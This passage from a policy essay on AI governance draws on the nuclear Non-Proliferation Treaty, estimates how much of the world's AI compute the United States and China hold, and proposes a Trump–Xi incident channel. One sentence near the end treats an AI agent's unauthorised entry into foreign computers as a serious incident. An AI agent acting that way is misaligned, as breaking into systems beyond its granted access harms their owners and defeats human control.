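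The UN could not force either host state to comply. It lacks money and inspectors, and its long talks on autonomous weapons have been unsuccessful. But states can negotiate elsewhere and then use the UN to bring in everyone else. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger promises on disarmament and access to civilian nuclear technology, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968. A similar sequence for AI would let developing countries bargain for capacity without giving every state a veto at the start, but it would also give them less influence over the first draft, which many of them complained about with the nuclear treaty.

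### The smallest group that would be enough

Estimates of computing capacity give a rough idea of how few states would have to agree. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) examined about 500 large AI computing systems and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. These shares are approximate because the data covered only 10–20% of the world's total as of March 2025 and Chinese companies may be more secretive. More recent evidence also points to a large American lead. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

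| Group | Share of capacity in the 2025 data | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | About 75% | Cover most frontier developers, if it restrained them alone |
| The United States and China | About 90% | Cover nearly all frontier developers |
| Those two plus Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | Slightly more than 90% | Also control most of the supply of advanced chips |
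| Every country except the United States and China | About 10% | Set conditions for access to their markets |

Judged by computing capacity alone, only the United States would have to agree. An American law would cover most frontier development, including much of the work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American. But the United States is unlikely to accept burdensome limits unless China does too, and computing capacity understates China's importance. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders with far fewer chips, and they release many of their models openly, so anyone can run them.

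The smallest group that would work is therefore the United States and China. The four chip suppliers would make an agreement easier to verify and to enforce against other countries, but they could not replace either the United States or China. The UK and the EU should also join early, because the UK has testers and the EU has a large market.

At their December meeting in Miami, Trump and Xi could begin by publishing the rules of the incident channel, defining an AI agent's unauthorised entry into foreign computers as a serious incident, and promising that each government will make its own developers stop any test that causes one. Trump could present this as a deal between two powers, without accepting any UN authority over American companies. Türk would have the start of one red line, which other states could later ask to join.
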